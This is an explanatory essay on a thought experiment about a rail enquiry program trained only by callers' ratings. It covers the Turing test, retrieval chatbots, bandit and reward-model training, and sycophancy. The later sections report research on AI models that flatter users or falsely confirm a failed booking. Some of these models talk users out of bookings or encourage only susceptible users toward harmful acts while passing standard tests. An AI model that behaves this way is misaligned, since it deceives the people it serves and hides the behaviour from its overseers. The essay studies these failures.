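# Can a narrow conversational system trained by user feedback pass as a human operator without understanding?

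## A narrow system trained by its users to sound like a human operator

The enquiry-line system is an imagined computer program that answers telephone questions about trains and improves only through the ratings its callers give it. After enough ratings, callers cannot tell it from the railway's human staff. The case uses a simple setting to raise an old question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, whether a machine that reliably produces the right words must also understand them. Nobody appears to have published the case in exactly this form, but the ideas it combines are older, and engineers have built systems that come close to it.

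Suppose a railway runs a telephone line for questions about times, fares, connections and delays. Half the calls go to staff and half to a program, and callers don't know which they have reached. The program has access to the timetable and some way of producing sentences. It can do nothing else, such as recommend a hotel, explain a joke or help with a child's homework. At the end of each call, the caller rates it from one to five on the keypad. An automatic procedure then makes replies like the well-rated ones slightly more likely and replies like the badly rated ones slightly less likely. No engineer writes rules for the program or corrects its mistakes. After millions of calls, the railway asks callers whether they spoke to a person or a machine, and they guess right half the time, which is no better than chance.

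Callers use varied language even when the subject is narrow. They say hello, change their minds halfway through a sentence and mention that they have to be at a funeral by noon. The program needs suitable replies to all of that to keep its ratings high. So "no other competence" has to mean no competence beyond what a clerk needs on the telephone, which includes much more than knowing the timetable.

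Britain's real rail enquiry service once used an automated voice that fell well short of sounding like a human operator. The Word Aligned blog post *Turing Tests and Train Trackers* describes it as polite and lively but "a bit thick". It kept apologising and repeating what the caller had just said, and it made no attempt to pass for a person.

### Expert systems

The classic way to build such a program is as an expert system, which answers questions in one field by applying facts and rules that people have written. BusTUC (Amble, 2009) is an expert system that answers typed questions, in Norwegian or English, about buses in Trondheim. It is probably the real system most similar to the enquiry line. It went onto the bus company's website in 1998 and had answered more than three million queries by 2009. Its rules cover grammar and vocabulary as well as routes, so passengers can type ordinary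 sentences.

Amble reproduces a complaint that shows how an expert system improves. A passenger wrote that the program kept proposing long ring routes when bus 7 went straight through the centre. The system's maintainer traced the fault. Bus 7 nominally involved a change in the centre, but passengers did not actually have to change there. The database lacked that fact, so the program's rule of preferring direct routes to routes with a change favoured the ring routes. The maintainer added the missing fact.

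On the imagined rail line, a caller would make the same complaint by giving a score of one out of five, which contains no information about ring routes or hidden changes. Training could only make such answers rarer until callers rated some other answer higher.

### The Turing test and Turing's forecast

To claim that callers cannot tell the program from staff is to claim that it passes a version of the Turing test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he did not want the answer to depend on how people commonly use the words. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden computer and a hidden person, and has to decide which is which. The questions may be about anything. The computer passes if interrogators do no better than chance.

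Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. People often treat these figures as the pass mark. Shieber (2014), in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed*, points out that they describe a much easier test, because interrogators may be right 70 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and they get only five minutes. He was responding to the promoters of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a child with shaky English. They had announced a pass although judges identified the program almost 70 percent of the time. Shieber adds that by this weaker standard, one could argue that Eliza had succeeded some thirty-five years early. Eliza,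 Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, imitated a psychotherapist largely by repeating people's remarks back to them with the pronouns changed.

The number of judges also matters. If *n* people guess independently, each with an even chance of being right, the share of right guesses has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. With thirty judges that is about 9 percentage points, so a result of 60 percent would be hard to tell from guessing. With a million callers it is 0.05 points, and a result of 50.5 percent would show that something in the calls reveals the program. The railway can therefore measure precisely how well the average caller detects the program, but it learns much less about the best caller, since a linguist determined to catch the machine might succeed every time without noticeably changing the average.

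Callers also differ from Turing's interrogators in that they are trying to find a train and keep to that subject. A Turing test limited to one subject is called a restricted Turing test. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) used the term for the first Loebner Prize chatbot contest, held in 1991.

### What can vary

The enquiry line example covers a range of cases, and a conclusion about one may not hold for the next. The line might answer questions only about timetables, or also about refunds, lost property and complaints. If callers can ask about anything, the restricted test becomes the Turing test.

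PARLANCE, a spoken dialogue system described in the University of Cambridge's *Call of the wired*, adjusts its decisions according to positive or negative feedback from users, much as the imagined line does. Evorus, a chatbot from Carnegie Mellon University, relies on paid crowd workers, who compare answers to a user's question and vote for the best, whereas a caller hears only one answer.

Callers rate the service rather than how human it sounded, so an answer can score well even if it plainly came from a machine. Amble notes that BusTUC would reveal that it was a program by quickly answering a question such as how many days remain until a date years off, because no human operator could. The passenger might well give that answer full marks. Training on service ratings therefore makes a program sound human only as far as callers prefer it that way. If the railway asked after each call "Was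 that a person?" and trained on the replies, it would be directly training the program to pass as human.

Passing as human gets harder as the conversation gets longer. Shieber reports that one judge of Eugene Goostman estimated there was time for only four or five exchanges with each hidden party. A simple timetable enquiry may need no more than that, and a program with a few dozen good replies might get through it. An hour-long conversation about a missed connection, a lost bag and a disputed refund gives the program many more chances to contradict itself.

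Passing also depends on whether users suspect a machine. Someone who has no idea that a machine might answer will blame an odd reply on a bad line or a tired clerk. In *How my program passed the Turing Test*, Humphrys (2008) describes an Eliza-like chatbot that he put on the Internet in 1989. It swore, pried and accused people of lying, and he argues that it passed the test under some definitions of the rules. He considers surprise crucial, since most chatbots run where people expect them.

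Human operators can also sound like machines. An essay in The Paris Review observes that even informal customer-service calls contain stretches where the employee is plainly reading aloud. In *WebGreeter Fails Turing Test*, Bach (2009) describes an operator on a sales website who appeared to be a chatbot but was apparently a person. Staff who read from a script are easier for a program to imitate, and if the program passes, some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the script.

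### Narrow competence and narrow deployment

Unlike the enquiry-line system, most automated operators in service today are narrow only because of their instructions, a difference callers may never notice. Companies build them on large language models, programs that have learned from enormous quantities of text to continue almost any piece of writing. The company then instructs the model to answer questions about its trains, for example, and decline everything else. The underlying model may still be able to summarise a novel or correct software.

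If a user asked for the plot of *Hamlet*, both systems might reply that they can only help with train times. The general model could give the plot if its instructions were different. The enquiry-line system lacks that ability, so changing its instructions would make no difference.

A general model's success on a rail desk does not show that callers' ratings alone could have produced that performance, because the model could already use language before it took its first call. Similarly, an argument that the narrow system understands nothing does not automatically apply to the general model, which has learned from text about journeys, clocks, weather and funerals. Mixed systems also exist, since a company can adjust a general model using its own callers' ratings. The ratings then shape how the system uses abilities it already had.

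Amble compares BusTUC to a savant, a person with extraordinary skill in one domain and a very naive grasp of language outside it. The comparison fits the enquiry-line system but not a general model instructed to talk about trains.

### Four questions

People discussing machines like this one tend to conflate four questions: whether the system passes as a human operator, whether it is intelligent, whether it understands what it says, and whether it feels anything.

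Whether the system passes is settled by counting guesses about whether it is human, and the case stipulates the result. Whether it is intelligent depends on what intelligence requires, particularly whether skill at one task is enough or must extend to unfamiliar ones. Whether it understands depends on how its words relate to what they are about, for example whether "the 9.15 to Leeds" means a train to the system or is only a string that users respond well to after certain other strings. Whether it feels anything is a question about experience, which would remain open even if everyone agreed that the system understood timetables perfectly.

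Part of the confusion comes from the test's name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people sometimes use "the Turing test" to mean a purely behavioural condition that is supposed to be logically sufficient for mind, thought or intelligence. Under that usage, a system that passes is intelligent by definition, and anyone who doubts its intelligence seems to be disputing whether it passed. Turing instead offered the game as a replacement for a question he thought too unclear to answer.

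Familiar cases show that the four do not always occur together. A dog feels pain but could not pass as a human operator. The operator Bach met was apparently a human who understood English, yet came across as a machine, so understanding does not guarantee passing. Whether passing guarantees understanding is harder to settle. The best-known argument that it does not is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules.

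### Published relatives of the case

Rollo Carpenter came closest to proposing the enquiry line as an engineering project. MIT Technology Review's *How To Be Human* (2006) described him as a self-taught enthusiast whose chatbot Joan had just won the Loebner Prize. It reported that he planned to improve his programs with call-centre data and had begun working with a firm in Japan. His software stored what people typed to it and searched those records for the statistically best response. After nearly ten years online it held several million utterances, and he thought it needed at least ten times as many. He hoped his chatbots might eventually replace human operators.

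John Barnden, an AI researcher at the University of Birmingham and a judge that year, expected call-centre training to work for a program that handles customers' calls. He thought passing the Turing test would probably require broader knowledge. The transcripts that MIT Technology Review printed support his view. In one, Joan gave its age as 26 and, two replies later, as 9,432. People who ring about trains seldom ask the operator's age, so a fault like that could go unnoticed on an enquiry line for years without lowering any of the program's ratings. Carpenter's plan differs from the case considered here in one respect, because his software learned from what people said and not from how they rated it.

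Cory Doctorow's short story "Pester Power", published in *Communications of the ACM* in December 2008 and later included in *With a Little Help*, describes a fictional system that also improves through scoring. A student named Annalisa Mor floods inboxes and chat rooms with software agents that pose as people. Each agent measures how long it lasts before somebody deletes or blocks it, and the longest-lasting agents supply the variants for the next round. Computing time is cheap and human judgement is expensive, so she takes the judgement without asking. The railway gets it almost as cheaply, from people trying to catch a train. Doctorow's agent ends up as an independent mind on the Internet. But unlike a narrow system, it talked about every subject from the start, and a story is no evidence that the method would work.

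Stuart Armstrong's essay *The flawed Turing test* argues that a pass means less when the builders were aiming at the test. In the comments, a user called AndHisHorse describes a related thought experiment about someone whose only Chinese is the sentence "Does my reply make sense in the context of this conversation?" This person tries random sounds on an unlimited supply of Chinese speakers, keeps whatever they accept, and after an absurdly long time can hold conversations by rote. The commenter considers this memory without understanding.

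Another commenter, Said Achmiz, objected that the learner could not understand the answer to his own question, and that the number of possible conversations is infinite. A keypad score removes the first problem, because a training procedure can use a number without understanding the reply that earned it. The second is harder to resolve. Callers to a rail line have fewer kinds of conversation than a whole language allows, but they still phrase things in ways no earlier caller did, and a program that had only stored its well-rated replies would have no answer for them.

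## How ratings from many users shape what the system says

Training on ratings changes how often a program gives each of its possible replies. The effect depends on where those replies come from. A simple program chooses from replies somebody wrote in advance and counts which ones callers like. Rollo Carpenter's chatbots Jabberwacky and Cleverbot took their replies from the people who talked to them. Most newer systems train a language model to produce replies that people are likely to approve.

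### Choosing among stored replies

Suppose the enquiry-line system sorts questions into 500 types, such as "next train to Leeds" or "taking a bicycle to York", and has eight candidate replies for each type. Each reply is a sentence with gaps that the program fills from the timetable. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a call contains one question and that a score of four or five counts as approval. For every reply, the program stores how often it has used the reply and what share of callers approved. After each rating it updates the share:

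new share = old share + (result − old share) / number of uses

Each use of a reply scores 1 if the user approves and 0 otherwise. If a reply has 79 approvals in 99 uses, approval on the next use raises its approval rate from 79.8 to 80 percent.

The program also needs a rule for choosing the next reply. If it always used the reply with the highest share so far, a good reply whose first caller was in a bad mood would stay at zero and never be used again. If it chose at random, it would keep giving callers bad replies. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. One solution is to use the best reply so far on 90 percent of calls and a random one on the rest. Thompson sampling usually wastes fewer calls on bad replies. It keeps a range of plausible approval rates for each reply, draws a random value from each range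 and uses the reply with the highest draw. The ranges narrow as ratings come in, so a reply with few ratings is still chosen sometimes, while one with a long bad record almost never is.

Telling two good replies apart takes many ratings. Suppose callers approve of one reply 80 percent of the time and another 75 percent of the time. For a test at the 5 percent significance level with 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference), the number of ratings needed for each reply is

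n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.75)²

or about 1,090. There are 4,000 replies in all, so the railway needs about 4.4 million ratings. At 10,000 ratings a day that takes about 436 days. This makes no correction for multiple comparisons. Eight replies form 28 pairs, and a strict correction for 28 comparisons would roughly double the figure.

A bandit method can need fewer ratings because it soon stops using the worst replies. Distinguishing a reply that users approve 80 percent of the time from one they approve 50 percent of the time takes only about 36 ratings of each. If six of the eight replies had 50 percent approval, each question type would need about 2,400 ratings instead of 8,720, and the whole job would take about 120 days. The railway may not need statistical certainty either, since choosing the 75 percent reply by mistake would lose it only five approvals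 per hundred calls.

Rare questions are a bigger problem. The figure of 436 days holds only if every question type comes up 20 times a day. A question asked in one call in 10,000 comes up once a day, and testing its eight replies equally would take nearly 24 years. The railway's timetable and fares will have changed by then.

### Sharing ratings between similar questions

So far, a rating for a reply about Leeds has no effect on replies about York. This wastes ratings, because callers who like to hear the platform number probably like it whatever their destination. Suppose the 500 question types fall into 25 families of 20, and the same style of reply works best throughout a family. The program can then pool its ratings within each family, so it needs 25 × 8 × 1,090 ratings, or 218,000, which takes about 22 days.

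Fixed families are crude, and the program can instead describe questions and replies by their features, such as the destination, the length of the reply or whether it gives a platform. It learns one weight for each feature and predicts approval by adding up the weights that apply:

P(approval) = σ(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *f* is the value of a feature and *w* is its weight. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If mentioning the platform has a weight of 0.29, adding it to a reply raises the probability of approval from 75 to 80 percent. Calls about every destination help to estimate that weight.

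Sharing weights is the first step beyond memorising because it lets the program deal with questions that nobody has rated. When a new station opens, a program with separate counts has no ratings for it, but one with shared weights can predict which reply callers will like because it treats the new station as similar to the old ones. Sharing can also cause new mistakes. If callers approve of a brief "yes, that's fine" to questions about folding bicycles, the program may give the same reply about full-sized bicycles on trains that don't carry them.

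Neural networks can learn the features themselves. They turn a piece of text into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar uses tend to get similar lists. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot that encodes the conversation and every stored reply this way. It scores each reply by multiplying the reply's list and the conversation's list position by position and adding up the products, then gives the reply with the highest score. During its conversations with users it chose from 127,712 stored replies. A new wording can still lead to a suitable reply, which partly answers the objection that callers word things in ways no earlier caller did. But the program can only give replies that are already stored.

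### Learning from what users say

Jabberwacky and Cleverbot got their stored replies from users. Existor (2016), the company behind Cleverbot, explains the method by imagining a first version with no data. A user types "hello", and the program saves it as a good way to begin a conversation. From then on, it saves each thing a user says along with what came before. When a later user types something similar to a stored line, the program replies with what a person once said in response to that line.

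The method needs a very large store of past conversations. Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human* put the total at about 65 million and quoted Carpenter calling the program "a conversational Wikipedia". Existor said that by 2016 it had kept about 1.4 billion interactions, and that Cleverbot used 279 million of them to form its replies.

Rettberg (2004), in *Jabberwacky*, quotes the chatbot's publicity, which claims that it "uses only learnt material" and has no hard-coded rules. But *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford dissertation, lists both chatbots among rule-based systems descended from Eliza. They fit better in its category of retrieval systems, which copy replies from a collection of past conversations. According to the dissertation, these replies are always grammatical if the source conversations were, but retrieval systems are poor at keeping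 a conversation coherent and distinguishing subtly different contexts. That is probably why Carpenter's Joan contradicted itself about its age, since the two replies could have come from different people.

The system stores what people type, whether or not it is any good. John Barnden, the Loebner judge, warned in MIT Technology Review that a call-centre chatbot would have to avoid the abusive language that callers sometimes use.

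The method has a more basic difficulty on a rail enquiry line, where the caller and the clerk have different roles. When the program asks "Where are you travelling to?" and the caller says "Leeds", the program learns that "Leeds" is a good answer to that question, which is what a passenger would say. To learn what a clerk says, it would need recordings of clerks, which Carpenter's call-centre data could have provided.

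Hancock and colleagues built a "self-feeding chatbot" that combined imitation with a way of detecting failure. It first learned from up to 131,438 examples of small talk between people, and from 1,000 examples of whether a user seemed satisfied. It then chatted with paid crowd workers. If the worker seemed satisfied, the program saved the worker's next remark as an example to imitate. Otherwise it apologised, asked what it should have said, and learned to predict the worker's answer.

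The researchers tested whether the program could pick the right reply out of 20. Trained on 20,000 human conversation examples, it was right 30.3 percent of the time. Adding 60,000 imitated remarks and 60,000 corrections raised this to 39.7 percent. With all 131,438 human examples, the gain was smaller, from 44.7 to 46.3 percent. Adding 20,000 corrections helped about as much as adding 60,000 imitated remarks.

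The program got worse when it learned from its own replies. Accuracy fell from 30.3 to 19.3 percent when the researchers added about 33,000 of them to the smaller training set, and to 22.7 percent when they added only those that seemed to have satisfied the user. This matters for the enquiry line because callers rate only the program's own replies. Hancock and colleagues also say that imitating users may not work when the program and the user have different roles, although corrections still would. But callers often could not correct a reply about the trains, because they ring to find out the answer.

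Their workers corrected the program in ordinary language. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) had taken a similar approach to question answering. It combined reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and adjusts according to rewards, with written feedback from people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Earlier experiments had used scripted teachers.

### Training a language model on a reward model

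A language model can produce replies that nobody has stored, and far more of them than callers could rate. Engineers therefore usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a reply. The reward model then scores the language model's replies during training.

Reward models often learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two replies to the same question and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these choices to scores. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of replies a and b, then

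P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

When two replies have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A reply that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

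Each caller to the enquiry line hears only one reply, so they can't compare it with another. The railway could pair a five-star reply with a one-star reply to the same question, but the two callers may have had different standards. It could also train the reward model to predict approval directly, much as the weighted features did above.

The next step is to adjust the language model so that its replies score well. Write *x* for the conversation so far, *y* for a reply, π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives that reply, and π₀(y|x) for the probability under the starting model. Training tries to maximise

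average of r(x, y) − β × average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where both averages run over replies from the model in training. The second average, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. It is zero if the two models agree completely. The number β sets how much drift costs. Engineers include this penalty because the reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those it learned from. Without the penalty, the language model can drift towards strange replies that happen to score highly.

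In the best possible solution, the new probability of a reply is proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the starting model gives a curt reply 90 percent of the time and a courteous one 10 percent of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. The courteous reply rises to 23 percent with β at 1, 45 percent with β at 0.5, and nearly 100 percent with β at 0.1. A reply that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however well callers would have rated it, so ratings can only favour some of the replies the model could already give over others.

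Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rearranging the solution gives the reward as β × log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every reply to a given question. That term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reply's reward from the other's, so engineers can train the language model directly on pairs of better and worse replies.

### Feedback from users who rate nothing

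Most people don't rate their conversations, so researchers have looked for signals in what users do next. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a public chatbot made by Meta. They trained a separate model for each signal, such as whether the user wrote back or wrote at least 20 words, to predict it from the chatbot's reply. A new version of the chatbot then generated 20 candidate replies and used the one the model scored highest. Crowd workers compared its replies with those of the original.

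| Signal the chatbot aimed for | Lead over the original (percentage points) | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User writes back | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User reacts joyfully, in at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The lead is the share of comparisons the new version won minus the share it lost. Aiming for any answer at all from users made the chatbot more controversial and no better, and Pang and colleagues suggest that it was provoking people into responding. They also mention earlier work by Irvine and others that measured engagement by the retry rate, which is how often people asked for another reply.

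These signals would mean something different on an enquiry line. A caller who is told the time of the next train straight away says thank you and hangs up. A long call may mean the program has failed to understand the question, so training for long calls would reward such failures.

The content of users' messages can be more informative than the amount they write. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted the user messages in over a million logged ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5 percent were further attempts at a request with feedback or clarification, 4.8 percent were plain repeats, and only 1.25 percent expressed praise or satisfaction. The researchers had a language model use the feedback to rewrite the unsatisfactory replies, then trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer the rewrites to the originals. In a separate test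 on mathematics and other reasoning problems, where simulated users pointed out which step was wrong, the method raised average accuracy from 26.5 to 31.8 percent.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines feedback in logged conversations. Using the content of the feedback, as well as whether it was positive or negative, improved performance on short, human-designed test questions, but not on longer, more complex ones.

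*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a way to find which words in a reply caused a complaint. In its example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and objects. The model calculates how probable each word of its reply was, first without the objection and then with it. Training makes a word less likely if the objection lowered its probability, and more likely if the objection raised it. This can make the extra words less likely without doing the same to "yes". A low score entered on a telephone keypad would instead count against the whole reply.

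### An experiment on live users

The large-scale experiment most similar to the enquiry line's training was done at Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the hearts that people could add to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand got a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one, and then trained a language model on that score combined with scores for helpfulness and safety.

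Three versions ran with live users, each receiving at least a million prompts. The version that gave hearts no weight got about 1,000 hearts per million prompts. Giving hearts a moderate weight brought 9.7 percent more, and a heavier weight brought 28 percent more. The smaller gain only just reached statistical significance, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although the same user may have sent many. The larger gain is much too big to be a likely result of chance.

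Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The largest increases came in conversations about role-play, relationships and companionship. The heavily weighted version also started saying goodbye at inappropriate moments, because people had often given hearts to friendly farewells at the end of a chat. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Its helpfulness fell by 16 percent, compared with 4 percent for the moderate version. These declines are hard to reconcile with the researchers' summary that training kept the chatbot helpful.

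The experiment shows that very sparse feedback can change how a system talks to the public. It is weaker evidence for the enquiry line's training as a whole, because its language model could already converse. The other two scores, which the enquiry line lacks, also kept steering the model towards helpful and safe replies.

### What a rating contains

A rating records how much a caller approved at the moment of pressing the key. One rating on a five-point scale holds at most about 2.3 bits of information (log₂ 5), so a day's 10,000 ratings hold less than three kilobytes. A single score also has to cover every reply in a call, and there could be a dozen. A two might mean that the fare was too high, the voice was irritating or the third answer was wrong. Training on many calls can reveal that replies with a certain phrase tend to score badly, but it may never reveal the reason.

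A rating also cannot show whether an answer was true if the caller didn't know. A caller told that the last train leaves at 23.40 may give five stars, then discover at the station that it left at 23.10. Han and colleagues found that people often gave hearts to factual answers they took to be correct, yet the resulting reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. Ratings can also encourage sycophancy when callers prefer a pleasant answer to the correct one, but the caller asking about the train wanted the truth and had no way to check it.

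Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested how much this matters by training small language models every night on the day's work. In a simulated online shop, where simulated customers knew whether they had got the right product, a separate model read each customer's reaction and decided whether the shop's model should learn from that attempt. One version counted polite thanks as approval. Three of the five models trained with it collapsed after one night, because they had learned from customers who thanked them for trying but left with nothing. A stricter version ignored reactions that gave no clear verdict. Four of the five models trained with it did well for two weeks but had lost most of their gains by day 60.

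In a second test, the models handled customer service for airlines and shops, and the simulated customers could not see whether the booking or order had actually changed. The stricter version recognized their thanks correctly, but 80 percent of the conversations it chose to learn from were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of the two models fell from 23 to 4 percent. The cause of that fall is less certain than the 80 percent figure, because only three copies of each model ran under each condition, none ran without learning, and copies that learned only from real successes also fell, to 13 percent.

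Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do later, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking. The railway could similarly ask for its rating the next day, after the caller had travelled. These later ratings would reveal the mistake about the last train, but they would also include low scores from callers who got the right time for a train that then broke down.

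## When the answer users want is not the correct answer

A caller who gives the enquiry line five stars may be rewarding a true answer, a pleasing answer or a human manner. Most calls don't show which, because an answer like "Yes, the 9.15 is running on time" can be accurate, welcome and warmly spoken at once. When the truth is bad news, an accurate answer is unwelcome even if it is warmly spoken.

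Sycophancy means giving people the answer they want instead of the correct one. Flattery is its best-known form, but agreeing with a caller's mistake about the fare rules is also sycophancy, even in a neutral tone.

Training on ratings can produce sycophancy through Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people make it a target. If the railway collected ratings only to compare its clerks, high scores would be decent evidence of good answers, because callers usually like correct information. But an automatic procedure that adjusts a program to raise the scores reinforces any answer that raises them, including false answers that callers enjoy hearing. The scores go up, but they become weaker evidence that the answers are right.

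### A refund that does not exist

Suppose a caller asks whether she can get a refund on her ticket, and the rules say she can't. Suppose also that callers approve 90 percent of the time when they hear "yes" and 40 percent when they hear "no." They rate the call as it ends, before those who heard "yes" find out that they won't get the money.

A program choosing between two stored replies would quickly settle on the false one. By the formula used earlier for comparing replies, it needs only about 11 ratings of each to distinguish 90 percent approval from 40 percent.

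A language model trained on a reward model starts with its own habits, so the result depends on how strongly training penalizes drift from them. Suppose the model starts by falsely saying "yes" to 5 percent of these callers, and the reward model scores each reply by its approval rate, 0.9 for "yes" and 0.4 for the correct answer. In the optimal solution given earlier, the share of false answers rises to 13 percent when the penalty weight β is 0.5, 39 percent when it is 0.2 and 89 percent when it is 0.1.

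Now suppose the railway asks for the rating a few weeks later, when the callers who heard "yes" have tried and failed to get their refunds. Say that only 10 percent of them still approve, while approval of "no" stays at 40 percent. With β at 0.1, the share of false answers falls from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent, because "yes" is now less popular than "no".

In practice, only some callers would know the outcome when they rated the answer. If a share *s* of them know, approval of "yes" is 0.9 − 0.8*s*, which drops below the true answer's 0.4 only when *s* is more than 62.5 percent. The false answer can therefore get higher approval even when most callers know the outcome. Giving the true answer more kindly helps a little. If "I'm so sorry, I've checked and we can't refund that one" gets 55 percent approval, it is rated higher than "yes" once about 44 percent of callers know.

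### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out a general condition for this kind of training to make a model more sycophantic. It applies to users who reveal a false belief, such as a caller who says "My ticket's refundable, isn't it?" Let *p* be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with the user. In the best possible solution, training changes that share by

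p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the replies that agree, m₀ is the average over those that don't, and Z is the average over all replies. Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

Light training, with a large β, makes agreeing replies more common if they earn a higher average reward than corrections. With heavy training, a few very highly rated replies can matter more than the average. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time and every correction earns 0.5. Nine in ten agreeing replies earn 0.3, and the tenth, an especially charming one, earns 0.9, for an average of 0.36. The share of agreeing replies falls from 50 to 47 percent when β is 1, but rises to 85 percent when β is 0.1. A railway could test a lightly trained version, find it more truthful than the original, and then make it much less truthful by training it further.

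The factor p(1 − p) keeps the increase small when a model almost never agrees with the false belief at first. If the refund program had started with one false "yes" in 10,000 calls, the share of false "yes" answers would reach only 1.5 percent with β at 0.1. The increase is larger for a program that starts by guessing at the refund rules.

Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favoured agreement, and that the difference in reward between agreeing and disagreeing predicted which way the model's behaviour would move. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. To apply it, someone would have to identify the callers with false beliefs, which isn't possible from keypad scores.

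### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, four days after the release began. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

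OpenAI's checks before release didn't prevent this. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and went with the users' reaction. User approval had helped both to train the model and to judge the result, so a fault that users liked could pass both stages.

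OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It is uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and neither account reports a comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

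Experiments suggest that people rate sycophantic replies highly. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model rated its replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. Training on such ratings would favour the sycophantic model, even though talking to it also made people less willing to repair the conflict.

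People don't always want more sycophancy, however. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic version and asked participants whether they would want the same chatbot for a future task. If anything, they wanted the more sycophantic one less, although the differences were small. According to the study, this would make sense if companies had already tuned their chatbots to the level users prefer. The finding is only limited comfort for the railway, because although people may tire of praise, a caller who wants a refund will probably still prefer to be told she can have one.

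Ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open language models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It reduced how often one model, SmolLM3, gave up a correct answer when the user objected, from 53.4 to 48.0 percent.

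These models learned from preference data their developers had collected in advance, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from live users' ratings. It does suggest that if a railway adapted a general language model, the model could already be sycophantic before any caller had rated it.

### False confirmations and susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that closely resembles the refund example. The researchers trained a small language model from Meta on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. Training led the model to claim that the booking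 had succeeded, suggest that the user might not want to travel after all, or keep asking for details as if nothing had failed.

The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

In a setting modelled on therapy, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers designed some users to be susceptible, meaning they gave good ratings when the model encouraged them. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from details about their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were no different from the original model's.

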